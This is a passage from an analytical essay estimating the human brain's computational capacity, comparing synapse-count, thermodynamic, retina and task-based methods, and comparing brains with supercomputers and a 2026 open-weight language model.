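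AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as edges and each spike's arrival at a synapse as one traversal:

TEPS = synapses × average spikes per second

The brain has 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives between 1.8e13 and 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). In 2014 the highest-scoring computer, Sequoia, reached 2.4e13 TEPS, which is within that range.

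AI Impacts then converts the brain's TEPS score into FLOP/s. Across eight supercomputers, the median was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would run at 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s.

This estimate relies on the same count of synaptic events, so it isn't independent support for a figure of around 1e17. The brain's TEPS score is by definition its number of synaptic events per second. Dividing a trillion by 1.9 billion gives 526, so the conversion assigns 526 FLOP to each event, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 526 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic units against wiring in eight supercomputers. If they had given those machines ten times as many arithmetic units and the same wiring, the estimate for the brain would have been ten times as high. AI Impacts says it did not investigate whether brains have a similar balance.

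The TEPS score itself rests on several assumptions:

- **One spike carries about as much information as one traversed edge.** The timing of a spike might carry more. One of the researchers expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two.
- **Busy neurons have an average number of synapses.** If they have more than quiet neurons do, spikes reach synapses more often than the average firing rate suggests.
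- **The networks are similar enough to compare.** A point in the benchmark's network has about 32 links, and AI Impacts gives a neuron 3,600 to 6,400. But random networks are unusually hard to search, and the brain's many short connections should make its traffic easier to handle.
- **Only traffic between neurons counts.** Signals within a neuron, such as those between its dendrites, are left out.

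Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is more useful for comparing efficiency than for estimating FLOP/s. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, the best machine for large networks reaches 6.3e9 TEPS per watt. The brain runs on 20 watts and reaches between 9e11 and 3.2e13 TEPS per watt, or roughly 140 to 5,000 times as many.

One reason for the difference is that a synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it, while most computers keep the weights in separate memory chips. In *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the brain's physical limits, Jacob Cannell estimates that moving 1e15 bits of synaptic weights three centimetres to a processor would take about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

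### How two wrong estimates can agree

To apply the Landauer limit, one divides a rate of energy use by the energy per bit. An informal calculation that puts the brain at 8.5 exaflops uses an amount of heat instead:

1. The brain is about one kelvin warmer than the rest of the body and weighs 1,375 grams. Warming that much water by one kelvin takes 5,747.5 joules.
2. One logic gate must release at least 3.4e-21 joules each time it operates, so 5,747.5 joules would pay for 1.7e24 operations.
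3. A V100 chip has 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks 1e9 times a second, but performs only 1e14 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 transistor-ticks per FLOP. Dividing 1.7e24 by 200,000 gives 8.5e18.

The 5,747.5 joules are the heat it takes to warm the brain once. To give off that much every second, the brain would need 5.7 kilowatts, as much as two or three electric kettles use. At 20 watts, it would take nearly five minutes to give off that heat. Putting 20 joules per second into the same formula gives 2.9e16 FLOP/s, about 3 per cent of an exaflop.

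The same author supports the result with an estimate based on language. The author assumes that a person knows 100,000 signs (20,000 words for each of five senses), that every sign is connected to every other, and that the person reads 2.8 words a second. This gives 5e9 pairs of signs. The author squares this number, on the grounds that the mind uses and adjusts the connections at the same time, and multiplies by 2.8 to get 7e19 FLOP/s.

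But going through the connections twice, once to use them and once to adjust them, doubles the work rather than squaring it, so the corrected total is 2.8e10 FLOP/s. The author thought both original estimates were about right because they were within a factor of ten of each other, but after one correction to each, they differ by a factor of a million.

Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if each would probably have come out differently had the true answer been different. Neither of these would have, because neither calculation depends on how many synapses the brain has or how often its neurons fire.

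### Operations per joule and per kilogram

Whether the brain is computronium depends on how much it computes for its energy and mass, and on the most that matter could compute with the same energy and mass. The table uses 20 watts for the brain's power, 1.4 kilograms for its mass, and 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for its computation, a range that comes from counting synaptic events.

| System | Precision | FLOP per joule | FLOP/s per kilogram |
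|---|---|---|---|
| Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | 8-bit | 5e11 | 7e12 |
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 8-bit | 5e13 | 7e14 |
| Brain at 1e17 FLOP/s | 8-bit | 5e15 | 7e16 |
| Server with eight B200 chips | 8-bit | 5e12 | 5e14 |
| LineShine | 64-bit | 5.2e10 | not known |
| Fugaku | 64-bit | 1.5e10 | 7e11 |
| Landauer limit at body temperature | 8-bit addition | 4e19 | – |

The server is Nvidia's DGX B200, which weighs about 142 kilograms, draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and has a peak speed of 7.2e16 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Newer chips do somewhat better. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's efficiency and lists the most efficient supercomputer, KAIROS in France, at 7.3e10 FLOP per joule. The table includes Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, because its weight is known.

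At the middle estimate, the brain does ten times as many operations per joule as the AI server and about 1.4 times as many per kilogram. At the low estimate, the server is ahead on both. So the common claim that the brain is vastly more efficient than any machine depends on a high estimate of how much the brain computes, or on a comparison with supercomputers that do 64-bit arithmetic.

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg calculated that, at the average efficiency of the computers then in use, this assumes a brain that performs about 4e20 operations per second. A computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s at the peak efficiency of the AI server would need 200 watts.

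The standard estimate of the most computation matter could ever do comes from Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT. In 2000 he calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4e50 operations per second. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a physical system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05e-34 joule-seconds. For E, Lloyd used the 9e16 joules that a kilogram of matter contains according to Einstein's formula E = mc².

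The energy in this formula is the energy the computer contains, not energy it uses up, so the result belongs in the kilograms column and has no counterpart in the joules column. An "operation" here is also a much simpler step than a FLOP. Neither point matters much to the comparison, because the brain is almost 36 orders of magnitude below the limit per kilogram at 1e15 FLOP/s, and would still be 30 below at 1e21 FLOP/s.

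Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, because all of its mass would have to be converted to energy, and if it filled one litre its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees. We can use the limit to determine whether the brain is computronium in the strictest sense, but not to estimate what engineers could make from ordinary solid matter.

### The case for brain matter as computronium

*Thoughts On Computronium*, an online post from about 2020, argues that brain tissue may be the best computing material available for a very long time. The post uses Kurzweil's figure of 20 petaflops for the brain, which at 20 watts is one petaflop per watt. It lists the Fugaku supercomputer at 0.000015 petaflops per watt and calls the difference six orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 67,000, which is just under five orders of magnitude.

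The post then projects that computers will match the brain in about the year 300,000. It assumes that efficiency will keep rising by about 3 billion FLOP/s per watt each year, as it did between 2014 and 2020, when the most efficient supercomputer went from 5 billion to 26 billion. At that pace, the best machine would have reached about 44 billion by 2026. KAIROS reached 73 billion, which means that efficiency doubled about every four years. If that continued, supercomputers would reach one petaflop per watt in about 55 years. It may take less time, since the AI server already reaches 0.005 petaflops per watt at lower precision.

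The comparison by mass also contains an error. The post says that the K computer, the leader in 2011, achieved 0.00000008 petaflops per kilogram. But the post's own figures of 10 petaflops and 1.2 million kilograms give 0.000008, a hundred times as much. The error makes progress in the years after 2011 look a hundred times faster than it was, which makes the later slowdown look much worse.

Readers of the post raised three objections:

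- **The brain's figure is too high.** One commenter doubted that 100 billion neurons that fire a few dozen times a second could produce 20 petaflops. The post's author agreed that Kurzweil's firing rate is a maximum and that the real gap is probably smaller. With Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain's advantage over Fugaku falls from 67,000 to about 3,300.
- **Supercomputers are the wrong comparison.** Their designers do not try hard to save weight. The author looked up a graphics card, the RTX 3090, and found 0.0001 petaflops per watt and 0.016 per kilogram, seven and ten times as much as Fugaku. The figures for the card leave out the rest of the computer.
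- **Physics forbids it.** If computers are already within three orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, the commenter argued, the brain can't be six orders better than they are.

The last objection is wrong because the three orders of magnitude refer to the energy of a single switching event inside a chip, and a chip uses many of these events for each FLOP. In the table, Fugaku is more than nine orders of magnitude from the limit for 8-bit additions, so a brain six orders more energy-efficient than Fugaku would not break any law of physics.

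The post compares the brain only with machines that people had already built. Even if its arithmetic is correct, the comparison could show that brain tissue was ahead of the machines of 2020, but not that it is the best possible arrangement of matter.

### Whether the brain is near the limits for its kind of machine

Cannell makes the strongest case that the brain has little room for improvement. The case has three main parts, each of which raises the minimum energy well above kT ln 2:

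1. **Reliability.** The bare Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit. (An electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules.) Cannell argues that a switch working at that energy would be wrong half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it errs about 1 per cent of the time, and a dependable bit takes about 1 electronvolt.
2. **Analogue arithmetic.** A synapse represents a quantity by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. These particles move at random, so a precise result requires many of them. To match 8-bit precision takes about 100,000, which brings the minimum for all the brain's synapses to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
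3. **Wiring.** Every stretch of ordinary wire or axon loses energy as a signal passes. Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell estimates that the brain spends about 10 watts on computing and concludes that it is within roughly an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. He also attributes the brain's slowness to heat. A brain built the same way but running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and would quickly overheat.

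A reply called *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three parts. A machine needs a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but in principle it could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while the reply puts Cannell's analogue figure at about 6,000. Moving a bit takes no energy in principle. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires already carry current without loss if kept cold enough.

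Cannell answered that the essay was about conventional computers, the irreversible kind that people know how to build. Recovering the energy of a bit is a form of reversible computing, which hardly anyone is working on, and light waves are too large to replace the tiny wires on a chip. But when another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" implies a much stronger claim, Cannell agreed that the phrase should include "conventional".

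After that concession, the two sides mostly disagree about which limit matters. At 1e15 multiplications per second and 16 erasures each, the strict minimum is about 5e-5 watts, and the brain uses 400,000 times as much. This fits the claim that started the argument, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell's estimate of about one order of magnitude may also be right, but only for a machine that does analogue arithmetic and sends signals down wires that lose energy.

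Both figures depend on how much the brain computes. At an exaflop, the brain would be only about 400 times above the strict minimum. Using the brain's efficiency as evidence for a high FLOP/s figure is circular if the efficiency was calculated from that figure.

Cannell's argument about size is weaker because it assumes the brain loses heat only by radiation, when blood carries away most of the heat. Cannell's formula gives a temperature of about 1,180 kelvin for a brain a tenth as wide, but it doesn't show how small a brain could be.

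### Limits on brains made of cells

*Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, concludes that the human brain is at or near the limit of what neurons can do. The paper finds that heat alone would not stop a brain from growing to ten times its present width. Its argument centers on blood supply, which sets a tighter limit. Blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and their share doubles each time the brain's width doubles, so after three doublings they would fill more than half of it.

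In the analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, the tightest limit is signal speed. A larger brain has longer axons, and an axon must be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. They calculate that a brain with four times the volume would be only about 25 per cent better, or 15 per cent after making room for the extra blood vessels. At eight times the volume, it would be worse than the present brain.

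These percentages depend on how the analysis defines intelligence, as the speed with which a brain can compare an incoming signal with everything in its memory. On this definition every signal has to cross the whole brain, so distance matters a great deal. A brain that did most of its work in small regions and sent only the results over long distances would lose much less by growing. Real brains work partly this way, so the analysis probably exaggerates how much a brain loses by growing.

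Evidence about single axons is stronger. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes work by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on how thin an axon can be. Heat makes ion channels flip open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one random opening makes no difference, but in an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open at random less often, but the cell would need more energy to open them.

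Thicker axons aren't an easy improvement either, because doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Neurons therefore seem to have little room to become smaller, faster or more energy-efficient without getting worse in some other way.

Evolution brought some brains closer to these limits than others. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, but in primates most of them stay small. According to Scientific American, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, about thirty times the weight of the 1.4-kilogram human brain. A difference that large means that not all brains are as compact as cells allow.

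The noise that limits axons comes from proteins that heat can knock open, and nerve signals are slow because they depend on ions crossing a membrane. A metal wire has neither problem, and its signals travel about a million times faster than those in the fastest axons. Cells also have to grow, feed and repair themselves while they work, which takes space and energy that a manufactured chip can use for computing. The human brain may well be close to the best that evolution could make from neurons, but the same mass of other materials could compute far more.

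## Checking the total against tasks that machines perform

Energy and wiring limit how much the brain can compute, but they don't show how much computation its tasks take. Carlsmith's functional method starts from the tasks. The estimator finds a job that both a piece of the brain and a computer program can do, takes the FLOP/s that the program needs, and divides by that piece's share of the brain:

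brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

If a program needs 1e12 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. This method doesn't require deciding what a synapse or a neuron computes. But the estimate holds only if the program does the same job as that part of the brain, and if the rest of the brain is about as easy to replace.

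### Moravec's retina

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood pieces of the nervous system. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998), an extract from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives the best-known estimate of this kind:

1. The optic nerve carries the retina's output along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, and signals an edge or a movement there.
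2. A robot vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 1e6 × 100 × 10, or 1e9, instructions per second.
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 1e14 instructions per second.

Many instructions only move or compare data, so an instruction is not quite equivalent to a FLOP, but the difference matters little compared with the other uncertainties. The total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, and intended the figure for efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time.

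The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), Moravec recalls scaling the same retina figure of 1e9 by the number of neurons in the 1980s, which gave 1e13 for the brain. In the 1990s Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose to 1e14 with no change in the retina figure.

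Moravec also published the argument as a journal article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998). Anders Sandberg objected that tissues with different structures can't be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one.

### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

The retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. To capture more of this, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Carlsmith works out what two of these networks would cost for a whole retina:

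- **Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019)** modelled salamander cells. Their network takes about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of a single cell's output, but most of that goes on a first layer that many cells can share. For 2,500 cells the total is only 2.24e10, or about 1e7 each. A million cells would need 1e13 FLOP/s.
- **Batty and colleagues (2017)** modelled primate cells. Their network takes about 1e5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. If every cell needed its own network, the retina would need 1e14 FLOP/s.

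These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The table shows the whole-brain estimates Carlsmith gets by scaling each one up in different ways.

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | From 1e9 (Moravec) | From 1e13 (salamander) | From 1e14 (primate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
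| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

The estimates run from 1e12 to 1e20, and nobody has a good argument for choosing one row over the others. Even the retina's weight is in dispute. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, and that difference accounts for most of the spread in the third row.

The high figures probably overstate what the retina's job requires. The salamander network uses 2e10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that has to detect edges in order to recognise objects, uses half as much computation to process ten colour pictures a second, each with about 20 times as many pixels. The retina models were also built to predict spikes accurately, and there was little reason to make them as small as possible.

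However, both networks learned from a narrow range of scenes and don't model adaptation to light, so a full replacement for the retina might need more computation. The rest of the brain may also be harder to replace than the retina, which changes less with experience and passes signals mostly in one direction. Moravec expected the opposite, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Carlsmith treats the network models as only weak evidence for a total above 1e17 FLOP/s.

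### Recognising images

The visual cortex resembles the rest of the cortex more than the retina does, and image-recognition networks do at least part of its work. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses include the right answer about 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly how well a trained person does. The network uses 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so it would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match their pace.

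There is some evidence that the network and the cortex work in similar ways. Both contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that respond to curves and colours. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to recognise objects to predict how neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) would respond to pictures. The network explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses that was due to the pictures.

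But the visual cortex does much more than recognise objects. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkeys, the picture accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variance in activity in only about half of the neurons. So Carlsmith had to guess both what share of the visual cortex's capacity is used to recognise objects and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise them as well as a person does.

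For the middle case, he assumes 1 per cent of the visual cortex and a network 100 times as large. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the share of the brain is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent:

1e10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e16 if the share is 0.0001

The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a network that performs better on photographs unlike the ones it was trained on. Carlsmith's low case assumes 10 per cent of the visual cortex and a network ten times as large, which gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. His high case assumes 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex and a factor of 1,000, which gives 3e16 to 3e17.

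Carlsmith calls these inputs very made-up and doubts that the share has a true value. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which also locates each object in the picture, takes 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that network would raise the middle case to between 3e17 and 3e18, around an exaflop.

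Still, the method shows what a high total would imply. If the brain's work took an exaflop, and EfficientNet-B2 used as much computation as the brain does for the same task, the network would replace one hundred-millionth of the brain, or about 860 neurons. A network 1,000 times as large would replace 860,000 neurons, still a tiny part of the visual cortex. Carlsmith concludes that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 is probably not far too low, though he gives this evidence less weight than the count of synaptic events.

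### Drexler's comparison in 2019

The engineer Eric Drexler applied the same method to several tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked whether a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, had more capacity than a brain. The table converts his answers into FLOP/s for the whole brain.

| Task | Program's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
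|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten images a second | 1e10 | 0.1% | 1e13 |
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translating a sentence a second | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |

Drexler concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. The shares of the brain assigned to each task are guesses, but changing this conclusion would require every row to be wrong in the same direction by a factor of at least 100. If the brain's work took 1e18 FLOP/s, transcribing speech would be equivalent to the work of only about 86 neurons.

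This comparison is fair only for tasks that the brain does efficiently. If the task were mental arithmetic, which the brain does very inefficiently, the method would imply that a pocket calculator has more capacity than the brain. Vision and hearing are good candidates, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve them. Translation is a less clear case, and the system Drexler used captured the meaning of sentences only to a limited extent.

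Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, still put the brain much higher, at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They used this as their best guide to the computing power a machine would need for nearly all valuable human work, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the true requirement lay within four orders of magnitude of the brain, a range that starts at 1e16 FLOP/s.

### A language model in 2026

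In 2019 each program did one narrow job, so no machine did anything comparable to most of the brain's work. Large language models now write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce them one at a time.

For a model with published weights, anyone can estimate the running cost. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, but only 104 billion are active at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it contains many smaller networks and sends each token through just a few of them. The calculation has three steps:

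1. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A token therefore takes 2 × 1.04e11, or 2.08e11, FLOP.
2. The speed depends on the hardware. Assume 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read.
3. The model then runs at 2.08e11 × 50, or about 1e13 FLOP/s.

This is 1 per cent of 1e15 FLOP/s and a hundred-thousandth of 1e18 FLOP/s. A single copy would have to produce 4,800 tokens a second to use 1e15 FLOP/s, and 4.8 million tokens a second to use 1e18. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

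| Case | FLOP/s | Compared with 1e15 | Compared with 1e18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at 50 tokens per second | 1.0e13 | 1% | 0.001% |
| One copy at 150 tokens per second | 3.1e13 | 3% | 0.003% |
| One copy that also reads ten tokens for each one it writes | 1.1e14 | 11% | 0.01% |
| One copy with every parameter active | 2.8e14 | 28% | 0.03% |
| A thousand copies at 50 tokens per second | 1.0e16 | 10 times | 1% |

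The second row allows for K3.1 Pro Highspeed, a version of the model that runs at two to three times the normal speed, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The third row matters because a model has to process what it reads as well as what it writes, and a program working through a large body of code reads a lot.

Counting two FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and K3.1 Pro can handle about a million tokens at once. Moonshot reduced this computation by replacing some of the layers that use every earlier token with layers that use only a selection, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On very long texts, the true figure could still be well above 1e13.

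The model's memory is also small compared with the brain's. All its parameters, including the inactive ones, have to be kept in memory, which takes about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 1e14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. If a synaptic weight is comparable to a parameter, the brain has at least 36 times as many weights as K3.1 Pro has parameters.

Drexler likened mixture-of-experts models to the brain, which also activates different regions for different tasks. If the analogy holds, a fair comparison would match a model's active parameters with the active part of the brain, and its total parameters with the whole brain.

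### What these models can do

K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they carry out long tasks for real users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of independent work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With tools such as web search, it also scored 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. IT之家 also lists weaker results, including 31.5 per cent on Program Bench, where Opus 5.5 scored 65.

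The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest tasks that a model can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on its new software tasks.

For tasks this long, totals are a better comparison than rates. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 9.7e19 FLOP in 27 hours. A model the size of K3.1 Pro could process 470 million tokens with the same computation. If it finished the task in 10 million tokens, it would use about 2 per cent as much computation as the brain. If the brain runs at 1e18 FLOP/s instead, the model could process 470 billion tokens before matching the brain's total.

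The strongest models have also settled famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

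Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can work out how much computation these results took. Both companies offer their strongest models only through their own services, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* points out, and have not disclosed how many parameters are active or how many tokens and copies of the model the proofs required.

The Riemann proof was 17 million lines long. If a model the size of K3.1 Pro wrote each line once, at ten tokens a line, it used roughly 3.5e19 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in about ten hours. Finding the proof must have taken much more computation than writing it down, perhaps thousands of times more, but mathematicians had also spent many lifetimes on the problem.

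### How far the comparison reaches

Applying the functional method to K3.1 Pro requires a guess at what share of the brain does the same work. If the share is 10 per cent, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e14 FLOP/s, and if it is 1 per cent, the estimate is 1e15. For the estimate to reach an exaflop (1e18 FLOP/s), a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or 860,000 neurons, would have to do all the reading, writing and programming that the model does. That is hard to believe, though the objection from mental arithmetic applies here too. Writing is only a few thousand years old and programming less than a century, so the brain may do both very inefficiently.

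A single copy's speed can also understate the computation behind a result. Many models now reason at length before answering, in steps the user may never see. Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot, could use tools such as search engines 200 to 300 times in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Running a model for longer raises the total computation but not the rate, while running many copies at once raises both. Running 100,000 copies of K3.1 Pro would use an exaflop. If it took that many copies to match one person at some task, the low figure for a single copy would be misleading.

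The running cost also leaves out the model's training, whereas a brain spends part of its capacity on learning as it works.

Finally, a model can be better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. K3.1 Pro takes in text, images and video, but it does not have to keep a body upright or thread a needle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that robots were much worse than human bodies, and that some basic physical tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort. Better software might solve them on the same hardware, or skilled movement may take more computation than language does. We can't determine which is true from how much computation a language model uses.

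## Whether the brain's capacity was needed for its intelligence

The third premise infers from the brain's large capacity that human intelligence required hardware at the level of computronium. But a system can have far more capacity than its work requires. People who say that intelligence "needed" the brain's capacity may also mean any of three things:

1. No mind of any kind could do what people do with much less computation.
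2. No mind made of cells could do it with much less.
3. Evolution could not have found a mind that did it with much less.

The claim about computronium covers minds of every kind, so a single machine that did the brain's work with less computing power would refute it. Language models already do part of that work at about 1e13 FLOP/s. Most of the other evidence comes from animals and patients, so it applies only to minds made of cells.

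### The cost of brain tissue

The usual argument that humans needed their brain's capacity starts from how much energy the brain uses. According to Scientific American, the brain is 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns it uses 65 per cent. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use only about 9 per cent of their energy, yet they still have to spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the method of counting cell nuclei, argues that humans can get enough energy for 86 billion neurons only because their ancestors learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available.

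An animal that could do equally well with a smaller brain would need less food. A human brain 5 per cent smaller would save about 1 per cent of the body's resting energy, and natural selection can act on differences of that size over thousands of generations. Selection should therefore have removed tissue that did nothing useful. Carlsmith also thinks it would be very surprising if large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy were unnecessary.

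This is a good argument against idle tissue, but tissue can be useful without being necessary for intelligence. Selection keeps whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, including better throwing, a better memory for faces, or spare capacity in case of a head injury. An ancestor with a slightly smaller brain might have had a little less of each and still been able to talk and plan. Selection also acts only on brains that mutations can produce, and all of those consist of neurons, so we can't infer what other hardware would need from the resources that brain tissue uses.

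### Christiano's efficiency argument

Paul Christiano's suggestion that the brain is close to the most efficient method for some tasks applies to minds of any kind. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* gives his reasoning. People can perform an enormous range of tasks on an enormous range of inputs, so he thinks that for at least one task, on some inputs, the brain's method probably comes within one or two orders of magnitude of the best possible algorithm and uses much of the brain's capacity.

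His first example from computing is that many programs of the 1960s, such as those for sorting lists, were already close to the best possible. His second is SAT, the problem of finding out whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The crudest method tries every combination, and a formula with 50 variables has 2^50, or about 1e15. Much faster methods work on many formulas, but most computer scientists believe that no method does much better than the crude one on the hardest formulas, which would make even a poor algorithm nearly optimal on some inputs.

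If Christiano is right and the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, a machine that matched everything the brain can do would need at least roughly 1e13 FLOP/s. But the task that sets this minimum might be one that few people would call intelligence, such as keeping one's balance on wet rocks. The argument is plausible because it covers so many tasks, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about any smaller group of them, such as reasoning and language. The brain could be within a factor of 100 of the minimum for balance and still have far more capacity than reasoning and language require.

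### Counting neurons across species

A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are not obviously more intelligent. The number of neurons in the cortex seems to be a better guide. In 2005, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed traits that might predict intelligence across species. Roth told Scientific American that intelligence correlated tightly only with the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of their activity.

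The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 6 to 9 billion in the great apes. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain, but 97 per cent of them were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex.

These counts fit the view that human intelligence needs a cortex with more neurons than an ape's. But in 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. They used a different method, counting cells in a sample of thin slices, but that probably doesn't explain so large a lead over humans. The whale's count shows that 16 billion cortical neurons are not enough by themselves to produce human abilities, though a species might still need that many to have them.

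The comparison with apes is also hard to interpret. People have about two or three times as many cortical neurons as a great ape, and they can do things no ape can, like writing and mathematics. Perhaps there is a threshold between 9 and 16 billion cortical neurons. But humans also have language and learn from what earlier generations discovered. Because only one living species has reached this level of intelligence, nobody can separate the effect of extra neurons from the effect of everything else that changed.

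### Crows and parrots

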